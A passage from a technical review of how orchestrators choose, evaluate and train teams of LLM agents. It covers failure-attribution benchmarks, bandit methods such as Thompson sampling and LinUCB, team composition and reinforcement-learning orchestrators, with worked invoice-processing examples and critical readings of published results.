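| BLADE | Average of five sets from both benchmarks | 66.8% | 57.6% |

Better models explain only part of the progress. When GLM-5.2 simply read each Who&When log all at once, it named the right agent 62.5% of the time and the right step 17.9% of the time. Long runs remain hard, and DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. People find long runs hard too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each failed run, and their agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

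The higher scores on Who&When Pro need some discounting because its errors were inserted deliberately, which can leave traces. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed, so the labels are certain. Guo and colleagues found that a leftover log field revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 runs from one system, and they removed the field before testing. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step on its own. In runs from one text-game agent, it found the inserted error every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time.

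On another benchmark, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% accuracy. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, compared with 48.1% and 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The results on Who&When, where the failures are natural, are therefore more relevant to builders whose agents' errors arise in normal use.

An accuracy of 72% means that more than a quarter of failures would be attributed to the wrong agent. Totals over many runs are more reliable than single verdicts. In runs from Microsoft's Magentic-One system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' approaches blamed the web-browsing agent most often, which matched the human labels. The builder still has to divide such totals by the number of calls, since the busiest agent will tend to be blamed most. Mistakes also don't cancel out if the judge systematically blames one agent more than it should.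 Where possible, checking each agent's output before the next agent uses it is simpler. For example, if a program tests the extracted amounts before the comparison begins, a failed test identifies the agent whose work was wrong.

### What an accurate log still hides

The log covers only the agents that the orchestrator chose, even when every label is right and every failure is attributed to the right agent. In the invoice example, an orchestrator that always picks the agent with the highest score calls C every time. This creates a cold-start problem, where D stays at zero runs even if it would read 99% of invoices correctly.

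Choosing this way also corrects overestimates but not underestimates. An overrated agent gets more calls, and its failures lower its estimate, while an underrated agent gets no calls that could raise its estimate. A new agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 5% chance of failing its first run. If it fails, its smoothed estimate falls to 0.33, and the orchestrator may never call it again.

Updates also make old records misleading. If C's provider switches to a worse model, C keeps its 45 successes. With similarity and reliability weighted equally, C would have to fail eight times in a row before its score fell below B's. With 450 successes in 500 runs, it would have to fail 84 times in a row. If A's provider fixes its faults, A keeps its eight old failures, and the orchestrator doesn't discover the improvement because it doesn't call A.

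### Thompson sampling

To learn about agents with little history, an orchestrator can occasionally call one that doesn't look best. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this more often for agents whose reliability is uncertain. Before each call, the orchestrator draws a random success rate for every agent from a Beta distribution that describes that agent's record. It then calls the agent with the highest draw and adds the result to that agent's record.

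C's draws mostly fall close to 0.885. D has no record, so its draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that D's draw is higher than a given value c is 1 − c, so averaged over C's draws, D's is higher about 11.5% of the time (1 − 0.885). B, with its two successes, has a higher draw than C about 30% of the time. When a value is drawn for each of the four agents and similarity is ignored, C is called 62% of the time, B 28%, D 9% and A less than 1%.

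The shares then change quickly. D's chance of outdrawing C drops to 1.5% if D fails its first invoice and rises to 22% if it succeeds. Exploration lowers the expected success rate at the start to about 81%, compared with 88.5% for always calling C.

Because Thompson sampling gives every agent some chance of being chosen, a builder can also correct for bias in the log with the method Tsiourvas and colleagues use. The method requires each agent's probability of being chosen, which the builder can estimate by repeating the draw a few thousand times and store with the call.

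*Position* goes too far in describing Thompson sampling as Bayes-optimal in classical settings, which means that no other method would do better on average if the starting beliefs were right. With only one invoice left to process, nothing learned from a trial can be used later, so the best choice is C. Thompson sampling would still pick another agent 38% of the time.

### How Symphony-Coord selects agents

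Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, use LinUCB, a method that explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing at random. Their system makes each choice as follows:

1. It scores every available agent on how well its description matches the subtask, its past success and its recent reliability, and shortlists the top three.
2. It describes each shortlisted agent with a list x of six numbers: a constant, description similarity, current load, response time, reputation and availability.
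3. It computes a score for each and calls the agent with the highest:

   score = x · θ + β √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

4. When the reward r arrives, it adds x xᵀ to A and r x to a running total b, then sets θ = A⁻¹ b.

The weights θ predict the reward from the six numbers. The matrix A records which combinations of numbers have already occurred, so the square root is large for unfamiliar combinations. A larger β makes the system explore more.

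Because all agents share the same θ and A, the method helps less with cold start. The bonus goes to agents with unusual numbers, and the numbers of an agent that has rarely run may be ordinary. In a simplified version where x is always 1 and A starts at 1, the 72 past runs in the invoice example would give every agent the same bonus, 0.12β. If each agent had its own A, D would get a bonus of β and C only 0.14β. In one of Guan and colleagues' experiments, two of the five agents received no calls once the system had adapted.

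The selector seems to have learned mainly how far to trust descriptions. During training, the reported uncertainty about the weight on similarity fell by 61%, while uncertainty about the weights on load, response time and reputation fell by no more than 1.5%.

Guan and colleagues compared the whole system with other multi-agent systems on school mathematics, hard reasoning tasks and medical exam questions, using three base models. Its average accuracy was 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points above the best rival's, depending on the base model. Of the nine comparisons, it won five, tied one and lost three.

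A test on 100 medical questions shows what each part contributed.

| Version | No learned selection | With LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| No shortlist, no subtasks | 51% (single agent) | 73% |
| Shortlist | 74% | 79% |
| Shortlist and subtasks | 77% | 86% |

Guan and colleagues call LinUCB "the main driver", citing the rise from 51% to 73%, but always taking the first agent on the shortlist reached 74% without any learning. Once there is a shortlist, LinUCB adds five or nine questions out of 100, and chance could account for much of that.

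The evidence on changing conditions is stronger. In a simulation based on measured delays and error rates, Guan and colleagues suddenly made a strong agent perform worse. Before the change, 89% of calls completed without an error and in the right format, though the experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right. LinUCB, which kept learning, recovered after 69 calls and averaged 84% after the change. A copy that had stopped learning fell from 90% to 17%.

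The rewards do not solve the credit problem. The system runs each subtask several times, takes a majority vote, and gives a bonus to runs that match the majority answer. An agent that is right but outvoted gets no bonus, and agents that make the same mistake can earn one if their answer wins the vote. If the right answer is available during training, the system judges the final voted answer and gives every step the same credit or penalty. Guan and colleagues acknowledge the risk from shared mistakes. They keep the bonus small and suggest lowering it when an outside check contradicts the vote.

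### The case for a Bayesian orchestrator

*Position*, from May 2026, argues that orchestration should be "Bayes-consistent", even if the language models it uses are not. An orchestrator needs the probability that a task will succeed, but a language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text. These can be low because a near-certain answer could be worded in many ways, or high even when the answer is doubtful. The paper therefore proposes that the orchestrator keep explicit beliefs about a few things that matter for its decisions, such as each agent's reliability and whether the current result is right. The orchestrator would treat every message from an agent as evidence for updating these beliefs, and make another call only when the expected improvement is worth more than the call costs.

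The update multiplies the old belief by the strength of the evidence:

new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the message if the belief is true)^α

The exponent α weakens evidence from unreliable or overlapping sources. Suppose the orchestrator gives an extraction a 50% chance of being right, and a checking agent approves 90% of right extractions and 30% of wrong ones. With α = 1, an approval triples the odds and raises the chance to 75%. A second approval would raise it to 90% if the two checks were independent. If both checkers run on the same model, they will often miss the same mistakes, so the second approval should count for less. With α = 0.5 for that approval, the chance rises to only 84%.

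The argument is persuasive where errors have serious consequences and evidence builds up over many tasks. But the paper presents design patterns without experiments, and it acknowledges little evidence that orchestrators guided only by prompts perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities, especially on short, low-stakes tasks. Exploration also doesn't require a full probability distribution for each agent, since LinUCB explores without keeping one.

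In practice, someone also has to estimate how often a checker approves wrong work, and that rate can change when the tasks do. Working out the exact value of another call means considering every later decision it could affect, so the paper recommends looking only one step ahead. Even with consistent updating, the orchestrator will become confident in the wrong conclusion if the labels are wrong or the wrong agent is blamed.

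### Old evidence and the price of a trial

Guan and colleagues list three ways to handle agents that change: resetting the record, using only a window of recent results, and discounting old ones. A reset suits an announced new version, but it discards useful history if the update was minor. Keeping a tenth of the old counts is a compromise. C would then have 4.5 successes in 5 runs and an estimate of 0.79, so new results would soon outweigh the old ones.

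The fading described earlier multiplies an agent's counts by 0.98 before each new result, so the record of an agent that nobody calls never fades. If the program fades every record each time the orchestrator calls any agent, its estimates for agents that haven't been called gradually become uncertain again. After 100 calls to other agents, A's record would shrink from 20 runs to fewer than three. Its chance of drawing a higher number than C would rise from under 1% to about 5%, enough for the orchestrator to detect eventually that A has improved.

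A trial is worthwhile only if enough work lies ahead. If the builder could learn D's exact reliability and switch whenever D was better, the expected gain would be only about 0.8 extra successes per 100 invoices, because C is already good. Giving D twenty trial calls would lose about 7.7 successes compared with using C, since D starts with an expected success rate of 50%. It would take about 1,000 later invoices to make up that loss. Stopping after two or three early failures would reduce the loss, and the gain would be larger if C were less reliable.

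This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. An accounts department may not mind retyping one line of a small invoice, but a false accusation could drive away a supplier. For important invoices, the orchestrator can reverse LinUCB's approach by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. C then scores 79% and B only 29%, using the lower ends of their 95% ranges.

The department can also test D without relying on it. D could process old invoices whose correct contents are known, or work on new ones alongside C while the department uses only C's output. The second option doubles the number of extraction calls, but it tests D on current invoices and no supplier sees D's mistakes.

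## Choosing a team instead of a single agent

So far, the orchestrator has evaluated each agent separately. That is enough for reading a scanned invoice, which one agent can do alone. But the next subtask, comparing the invoice with the purchase order, might go to a team, and an agent's own record doesn't show how much it would contribute to a team.

### When the two best agents make a poor pair

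Suppose the department has 100 old invoices with known overcharges and runs three checking agents on all of them. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of overcharge | Invoices | E finds | F finds | G finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong quantity | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Item billed twice | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 75 | 50 |

E and F have the highest scores, but F finds nothing that E misses, so the two together still find only 80 overcharges. E and G together find all 100, although G is the weakest agent on its own.

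*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) uses a standard statistic, Yule's Q, to measure how far two models fail on the same questions:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

Each term is a number of questions. For E and F, Q is 1, the highest possible value, because F is never right on an invoice that E gets wrong. For E and G, Q is −1, because they never fail on the same invoice.

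The paper's selection method chooses three models from a pool of 11, favouring accurate models whose errors and answer preferences differ. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, these teams were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a team of the three most accurate models and about 71.9% for three random ones. Choosing for accuracy therefore added about 2.8 percentage points over random choice, and also choosing for differences added another 0.8. The models answered separately and a trained program combined their answers, so the experiment measures complementary knowledge but not the ability to work together.

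Real teams also fail to use some of what their members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that at least one of four models was right on 47.5% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, while the teams answered 28% and 36% correctly in two versions of the experiment. Similarly, the 100 overcharges that E and G find between them are the most their team could report. If combining their reports loses more than a fifth of these, E does better alone.

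### Compatibility and the cost of a handover

Agents with complementary skills can still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different halves of a maze map and let them agree on a route in their own words. In one conversation, one copy of grok-3 gave positions as row then column, while the other copy gave them as column then row. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone.

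Different models can also have incompatible habits. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the other only with a light whose meaning they have not agreed on. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for a cat, which worked well when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2 read "on" as a dog. The first player could also give up some reward to show the animal directly, which guaranteed a moderate payoff. The models consistently did this once they shared a written set of general rules for coordinating.

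*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance drops when two models have to work together on 32 puzzles that one model could usually solve with all the information. It split the information between the two models and scored their result from 0 to 1. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of the much weaker gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. Pairing GPT-5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro with gpt-4.1-nano also lowered their scores, whichever model went first. All three mixed pairs included gpt-4.1-nano, so they don't show whether two strong models from different companies would work poorly together.

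Sun and colleagues recovered about 38% of the loss by telling pairs of identical models to state only facts they had been given, ask for missing ones, combine both views and recheck the answer.

Which model fills which role also matters. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried all 16 ways of assigning four models to two roles, a planner that breaks down the task and an executor that carries out the steps. They compared each mixed pair with same-model teams at the same average cost. For example, if two copies of a cheap model cost $1 per task and succeed 40% of the time, and two copies of a strong one cost $3 and succeed 60% of the time, a mixed pair costing $2 has to succeed more than 50% of the time to do better.

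On software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 percentage points. With the roles reversed, the same models scored 8.1 points below it. The paper's introduction suggests that the reversal lowered the score by 36 points, but the detailed results give that figure for a different pair, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1. On questions about financial documents, where all four models scored about the same, no pairing made much difference. The 44-point gain is the best result from 12 mixed pairings on the most favourable of five benchmarks, so luck probably contributed. Still, the results are direct evidence that a pair's performance depends on more than the quality of its members.

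### Too many teams to try

A builder can't test every possible team from a large pool of agents. Ten agents can form 120 teams of three, 100 agents can form 161,700, and 1,000 agents can form about 166 million. Each team can also be connected in 64 ways, because three agents have six possible one-way links, each either present or absent.

Scoring a team also takes a lot of computation. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only way to evaluate a structure is to run the complete system on a task. The 9,759 agents in AgentSearchBench form about 47.6 million pairs. Running every pair once on a single task would take over 700 times as many runs as the whole benchmark did.

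One shortcut is to try different models only in the role that limits the team's performance. Jiang and colleagues estimate how much a better planner and a better executor would each improve performance, so that a builder can decide which role to keep fixed.

Another shortcut is to reuse teams that have worked on similar tasks. The number of candidates then depends on the length of the log of past runs, not on the number of possible combinations. The 4,076 tools in the Seal-Tools dataset could form about 11 billion groups of three, but its log contains only 14,076 graphs. The drawback is that a new agent can't join a team until someone adds it in some other way.

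### How ASRL ranks old teams

Song and Zhao take this approach in ASRL, their method for teams. Each candidate is the calling graph of a past run, and the method has three steps:

1. A program turns each graph into text. It follows every branch from the root, listing the name and description of each tool, with arrows to show which called which.
2. An embedding search or a language model compares these texts with the subtask and makes a shortlist.
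3. A scorer ranks the shortlist, and the orchestrator reuses the graph with the highest score.

A team's score has the same four parts as a single agent's, but cooperation is a weighted sum of the five statistics used to compute the structure score: the number of nodes, the number of links, the greatest depth, the average number of branches and the number of different tools.

These numbers describe a team's shape and size, not how well its members cooperate. A chain that sends an extraction agent's output to a comparison agent gets the same cooperation score whether or not the two agents use the same date format. The formula also ignores the subtask, so a graph's cooperation score is the same for every request. In a tree, the number of links is always one less than the number of nodes, so one of the five statistics is redundant.

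### Testing the perfect scores

ASRL chose the recorded graph every time on all eight datasets. In the table, a language model made the shortlist and the choice without ranking on every dataset except GUI-360° and Seal-Tools. Song and Zhao used embedding search on those two.

| Dataset | Average calls per graph | Reported shortlist success | Top-1 without ranking | Top-1 with ASRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
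| agent-data_protocol | 7.14 | 91.2% | 91.33% | 100% |
| Who&When | 7.91 | 98.77% | 98.14% | 100% |
| GTA | 2.43 | 95.02% | 87.07% | 100% |
| MCPToolBench++ | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MedAgentBench | 2.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRAIL | 4.56 | 99.9% | 98.92% | 100% |
| GUI-360° | 6.66 | 83.5% | 17.6% | 100% |
| Seal-Tools | 2.56 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

On six of the eight datasets, the accuracy is higher than the reported share of requests for which the shortlist contained the right graph, which should be impossible. The gap is widest on GUI-360°, where the right graph was missing from the shortlist for 16.5% of requests. One possible explanation is that the accuracy covers only requests for which the shortlist contained the right graph. If so, the complete system was right on at most 83.5% of GUI-360° requests.

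Graphs in MCPToolBench++ contain one call on average, so almost every "team" is a single tool. When choosing that tool directly, the best method was right 77.57% of the time, yet even plain embedding search scored 100% on the graphs. A graph with one call has no structure to add, so this result doesn't support Song and Zhao's explanation that graphs do better because of "richer structured context".

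The dataset has 1,509 graphs and only 87 tools, so many graphs must contain the same tool. If any graph with the right tool counts as correct, the task is no easier than choosing the tool. If only the original graph counts, the tool alone doesn't identify it. The perfect score therefore suggests that the stored text contained clues to the original request, or that the test offered only a few candidates.

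Song and Zhao treat ASRL's 100% match on Who&When, the dataset of failed runs, as a success, although it means that ASRL recommended a team from a failed run every time. They had previously counted a lower match as better.

Even a valid score of 100% would show only that ASRL can find the graph recorded for a request. A new request has no recorded graph, and the most similar old team may not be able to complete it. Song and Zhao conclude that their method improves task success, but they did not run any of the recommended teams. A builder who reuses old teams should at least remove failed runs from the log, then test the top candidates on requests that are not in it.

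### Buying a team on a budget

*Automated Composition of Agents* (Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) builds new teams by treating selection as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the items with the most total value without exceeding a budget. A language model lists up to six skills the job requires, rates the importance of each from 1 to 10 and writes test questions for each. A search then finds candidates for every skill.

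Their "offline" version maximises the total similarity between the chosen agents and the skills, subject to the budget. The "online" version tries each candidate on the test questions and asks a language model whether the agent helped. A candidate's value is the total importance of the skills it demonstrates that the team doesn't yet cover. The program adds the agent if value divided by cost is at least

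threshold = (U × e / L)ᶻ × L / e

Here z is the share of the budget already spent, L and U are the assumed lowest and highest ratios of value to cost, and e is about 2.718. If L is 1 and U is 20, the threshold starts at 0.37, rises to 2.7 when half the budget is spent, and reaches 20 when all of it is spent. The program accepts almost any useful agent at first, then becomes stricter to save money for a better one.

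Counting only the skills a team still lacks prevents the mistake of pairing E with F. Once E covers prices and quantities, F adds no new skill, while G still adds the ability to find items billed twice.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on customer conversations about travel and mortgages, with a supervisor agent delegating work to the chosen team. The pool had about 117 agents, each with a nominal price of $1. Ten were decoys that had descriptions similar to those of the right agents but no tools. Every agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

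| Selection method | Travel, conversations completed | Mortgage, conversations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 7% | 7% |
| Best description match for each skill | 23% | 37% |
| Offline, $3 budget | 16% | 67% |
| Online, $3 budget | 23% | 40% |
| Offline, $6 budget | 17% | 70% |
| Online, $6 budget | 40% | 87% |

With $6 to spend, the online version bought five agents in each domain. Choosing agents by matching their descriptions also selected five for mortgages, so the rise from 37% to 87% did not come from a larger team. But with only $3, the offline version, which runs no trials, did far better on mortgages than the online version, so testing agents is not always the better use of a small budget.

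The trials helped largely by exposing the decoys, which description matching often chose, so the gain would probably be smaller in a pool without decoys. The trials also took 10 to 30 minutes, which is reasonable for a team that will work for months but too long for processing one invoice. The program tests agents one at a time, and although Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that components can help or hinder one another, they leave testing combinations to future work.

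### Building a system from a registry

Athrey and colleagues automate more of the process in AutoMAS, a system from Cisco. A developer describes the desired application, and a language model divides it into subtasks. For each subtask, the system searches a registry of agents with the two-step method described earlier. It can keep several candidates per subtask, so the finished application can use another agent if one is unavailable or too slow.

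Because this search treats each subtask separately, it can choose agents that don't work well together. Athrey and colleagues therefore add a critique step, in which a language model reviews the choices. In the broader form of this step, the model reviews the whole plan and can check whether one agent's output suits the next agent's input.

On the registry of 199 tools, critique raised Top-1 accuracy from 70.0% to 73.5%. That experiment used the narrower form of critique, which covers only one subtask and its candidates, so the gain is not evidence of better compatibility. In a separate test with 103 tools, critique covered the whole plan and raised the F1 score for choosing the right tools by 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of task.

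The second test compared the plans with reference plans without running them. A language model judged that 59.3% of the plans produced before the critique was added matched completely. Some of the others might have worked, since a plan can divide a job differently and still finish it. A matching plan could still fail because two agents use different formats.

### Learning who should talk to whom

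The methods above pay little attention to how agents within a team are connected. Yang and colleagues arranged agents in a chain, a star, a debate and a fully connected network, and found that accuracy on three benchmarks varied by up to 10% with the arrangement. Because these structures were fixed, the result suggests how much a good choice might improve accuracy but doesn't measure the gain from a learning method. They also observe that the learned structures available by 2025 covered narrow domains or small pools.

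Newer systems learn the links between agents in different ways. The system in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to good results. In each round, every agent chooses whether to broadcast a message, ask another agent, debate, check something with a tool or work alone, and these choices form the network. *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) builds on an earlier system that adds one agent at a time, choosing each role based on the team so far. That system learned from teams that had solved their training task. The system in *GoAgent* (2026) selects whole groups of agents and then the links between them.

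More links between agents mean more messages, so *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) subtracts a communication penalty from the value of the result. The penalty is smaller for requests that single agents usually fail, where discussion is more likely to justify the extra messages.

Training on the results of whole teams accounts for misunderstandings between members, which adding up individual scores misses, but each training example requires a full team run. These systems mostly choose among roles, such as planner or checker, which a developer creates by giving a model different instructions. Independent agents with their own tools and formats would be harder to combine.

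### Testing particular pairs

The experiments on mazes, puzzles and planning measured how particular pairs work together, but the pairs were language models under controlled conditions, not agents from a marketplace. ASRL, the knapsack method and AutoMAS choose teams without such measurements. WorkflowOps's matrix of past collaboration, described earlier, comes closer to providing them.

*The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025) proposes a way to build teams without test questions that have known answers. The method has models talk in pairs, measures how closely the meanings of their messages fit together, and builds teams from the resulting network. But two models can have a coherent conversation and still make the same mistake, as E and F would if they agreed that an invoice billed twice was correct.

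A builder can measure joint success directly once each role has only a few candidates. Three candidates for extraction and three for comparison make nine pairs, and trying each pair on 20 old invoices takes 180 team runs. If a pair succeeds 80% of the time, its measured success rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The builder could therefore spot a pair whose agents keep misreading each other's dates, but couldn't reliably tell which of two good pairs is better.

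## Training the orchestrator on past runs

The methods described so far mostly use past runs to compute numbers for agents or teams, such as reliability estimates or the running totals of a bandit method, and they leave the orchestrator itself unchanged. Past runs can also change the orchestrator. A builder can store lessons from them as text for the orchestrator to read before it decides, or adjust the weights of its language model by reinforcement learning.

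Companies don't always disclose which method they use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, reports that the developers of Kimi's Agent Swarm have disclosed that they train its orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic document how Codex and Claude Code delegate work, but the survey found no statement on whether either company trained that behaviour.

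### Why a final reward teaches slowly

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a run as a series of steps. At each step the orchestrator either calls an agent and receives a small negative reward for the cost, or stops and receives a task reward R between 0 and 1. Over a run, these rewards add up to task reward minus weighted cost, the same trade-off as earlier. The orchestrator receives the penalty for a call immediately but finds out whether the call helped only at the end of the run.

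If the invoice orchestrator makes three calls, each of which lowers the reward by 0.02, and the letters are correct, the run earns 0.94. That total doesn't show whether choosing agent C for the extraction made any difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, runs the same task several times and compares each run's total with the group's average. In its basic form, it makes every decision in an above-average run more likely and every decision in a below-average run less likely. If the orchestrator rightly chose C but then picked a poor comparison agent, and the run scored below average, training would discourage both choices.

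These mistakes average out slowly over many runs. If calling C instead of A raises the success rate of the whole job from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 runs with A and 200 with C before the difference is twice its standard error. Each run has to carry out the whole job, including the other agents' work. The runs also have to come from the orchestrator in training, or a recent version of it, so a builder can't simply apply GRPO to old logs.

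One remedy is to change a single decision and keep the rest. *COLLATOR* (2026) describes an orchestrator that writes a complete plan. The training program alters one field of the plan, runs both versions and credits the difference in reward to that field. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) saves a lot of computation by avoiding the extra runs. Instead, a language model grades each proposed decision against a rubric. The grader is given the correct answer and an expert's decision, so it may penalise a good decision that the expert didn't think of.

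### SkillOrchestra's handbook

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that learns without changing the orchestrator's weights. It writes a "skill handbook" in five steps:

1. For each training task, the system makes several runs with different agents at the same stage, such as searching or writing code.
2. A language model compares a successful run with a failed one and describes the missing ability as a skill, for example "symbolic logic".
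3. The system counts each agent's successes and failures on each skill, and estimates its cost.
4. It marks a skill for splitting if an agent's results vary widely within it, and two skills for merging if the agents' records on them look the same. A language model reviews these changes.
5. It tries different versions of the handbook on separate tasks and keeps the one that works best for the orchestrator in question. A weak orchestrator may confuse narrow skills, so it may do better with broad ones.

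During a run, the orchestrator decides what kind of operation comes next and how much each skill matters for it. It then calls the agent with the highest score:

score = sum over skills of (weight × successes / (successes + failures)) − λ × cost

This is skill-conditional reliability, with a language model defining the skills. In the invoice example, suppose C's 45 successes were on 38 of 40 printed tables and 7 of 10 handwritten notes, and A's 12 were on 3 of 10 tables and 9 of 10 notes. If both cost the same and a scan is 70% about tables, C scores 0.88 and A 0.48. If the scan is 80% about handwriting, A scores higher, 0.78 to 0.75, despite its worse overall record.

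The paper compares SkillOrchestra with orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning (Router-R1 and ToolOrchestra) and with large models that had no special training. The first test covers seven question-answering datasets. The second uses FRAMES, a set of questions that require searching and combining several facts.

| Test | Orchestrator | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets | Router-R1 | 41.6% | $0.52 |
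| Seven datasets | SkillOrchestra | 47.4% | $0.38 |
| FRAMES | ToolOrchestra | 76.3% | $92.70 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 74.6% | $120.40 |
| FRAMES | Gemini 3 Pro | 78.9% | $1,729.30 |
| FRAMES | SkillOrchestra | 84.3% | $72.70 |

SkillOrchestra's learning also cost about 700 times less than Router-R1's and 300 times less than ToolOrchestra's. Router-R1 trained on 14,000 examples, while SkillOrchestra used fewer than 50 per dataset to write its handbook and the same number again to select a version of it.

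*SkillOrchestra* attributes part of its advantage to avoiding "routing collapse", where a trained orchestrator keeps calling the same model. Router-R1, for example, sent 98% of its calls to Llama 3.1 70B. But SkillOrchestra also sent every search call on FRAMES to one model, Qwen3-32B, the cheapest available for searching. Always calling the same model is therefore fine if that model is good enough and cheap.

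Small training sets can make the models' scores unreliable. In a handbook for competition mathematics that the paper reproduces, most skills list a single example problem, and several models have scores of exactly 100% or 0%. Each model solved only two to five of 20 problems. Agent B had the same problem, and the same correction would help here.

### HERA's experience library

Li and Ramakrishnan's system HERA, which Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Experience as a Compass*, describe, stores advice about whole plans instead of scores for agents. It answers questions by searching Wikipedia, with agents for roles such as splitting a question, retrieving passages and checking evidence. During learning, the orchestrator writes several plans for the same question and the system runs them all. It ranks the runs by the quality of the answer, then by the number of tokens used. The orchestrator explains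 in words why some plans did better, and the system stores each explanation with two further details:

- the kind of question it applies to
- its utility, which is how often plans that used it later succeeded

The system merges similar lessons and deletes those that conflict or rarely help. For a new question, it retrieves lessons with high utility, but also favours ones that it has seldom used and that differ from those already chosen. This lets the system test new lessons, much as a bandit method tests new agents.

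HERA also rewrites the agents' instructions. When the orchestrator attributes a failure to an agent, the system tries several new versions of that agent's instructions on the failed runs. This depends on identifying the right agent, which language models often fail to do. Rewriting instructions can also make the library out of date, since a lesson may have a low utility because an agent performed poorly before its instructions were improved.

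Li and Ramakrishnan report that HERA improves on recent systems by an average of 38.69%, but its gains over the best rival on each dataset are much smaller. With a Qwen3-14B orchestrator, HERA scored an F1 of 35.8 on MuSiQue, against 27.1 for the best rival. It led by 0.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.3 on AmbigQA, and trailed by 5.0 on HotpotQA and 3.3 on Bamboogle. HERA's agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, while most rivals used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so some of the lead on MuSiQue may come from the difference in models.

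HERA used fewer tokens than some other systems. With a smaller Llama orchestrator, it used about 4,700 to 6,600 tokens per question on most datasets, while CORAG sometimes used 20,000 or more. Learning requires additional computation to run every trial plan.

### From Puppeteer to E3-Orch

In 2025, Dang and colleagues presented Puppeteer, an early orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. After each step, a central "puppeteer" uses the state of the task to choose which agent acts next. Feedback from the runs adjusts how it orders and prioritises the agents.

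*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) retested Puppeteer on seven benchmarks of mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions. With small Qwen2.5-7B agents, Puppeteer scored 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points higher than MAS-ZERO, the best system without a trained orchestrator. The paper's own system, E3-Orch, scored 3.7 to 9.0 points higher than Puppeteer.

E3-Orch first sets a milestone, an intermediate goal that it can check. It splits the milestone into subtasks, assigns each to an agent and runs independent subtasks at the same time. It uses the results to set the next milestone. To find out which decisions helped, the training program makes two complete runs and then returns to selected decisions in them. For each decision, it keeps everything that came before, tries alternatives and runs each alternative to the end, for a total of 16 runs per task.

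The program scores a decision by how many of the runs that followed it succeeded. Starting from the same belief as the Beta method, it calculates

reward = probability that this decision's success rate is higher than that of a decision that failed in all of the same number of runs

The reward accounts for the amount of evidence, so a decision that succeeds in its only run gets 0.83, while one that succeeds in four out of four gets 0.996. But a decision that succeeds in two out of four already gets 0.92, so the formula distinguishes mediocre decisions from hopeless ones better than from excellent ones. Other rewards favour decisions that cost less than the alternatives and plans that software can execute. When Liu and colleagues replaced the branching runs with independent ones, scores fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points.

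E3-Orch scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest rival on each benchmark, with 1.16 to 1.59 times the rival's performance per weighted token. Training took 36.2 hours, compared with 40.6 for AgentFlow, another trained orchestrator.

E3-Orch chooses agents from short profiles that give an anonymous name such as "model_a", the available tools, and the agent's rank for ability and cost. The builder supplies these ranks, which don't depend on the agent's record. In the published configuration, both agents run on the same model. The "stronger" one can read 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, and the researchers count its tokens as twice as expensive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choosing between agents with different skills.

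The profiles make it easy to add an agent. Liu and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, without retraining the orchestrator, and scores rose by 1.7 to 3.1 points. MasRouter, a rival with a more rigid selection method, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points on average when Liu and colleagues extended its agent pool or profiles. But the new model's profile correctly ranked it as the strongest agent, and they acknowledge that they assume accurate, stable profiles. A builder could calculate the ranks from past runs with the smoothed success rates described earlier, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

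### Feedback before the final answer

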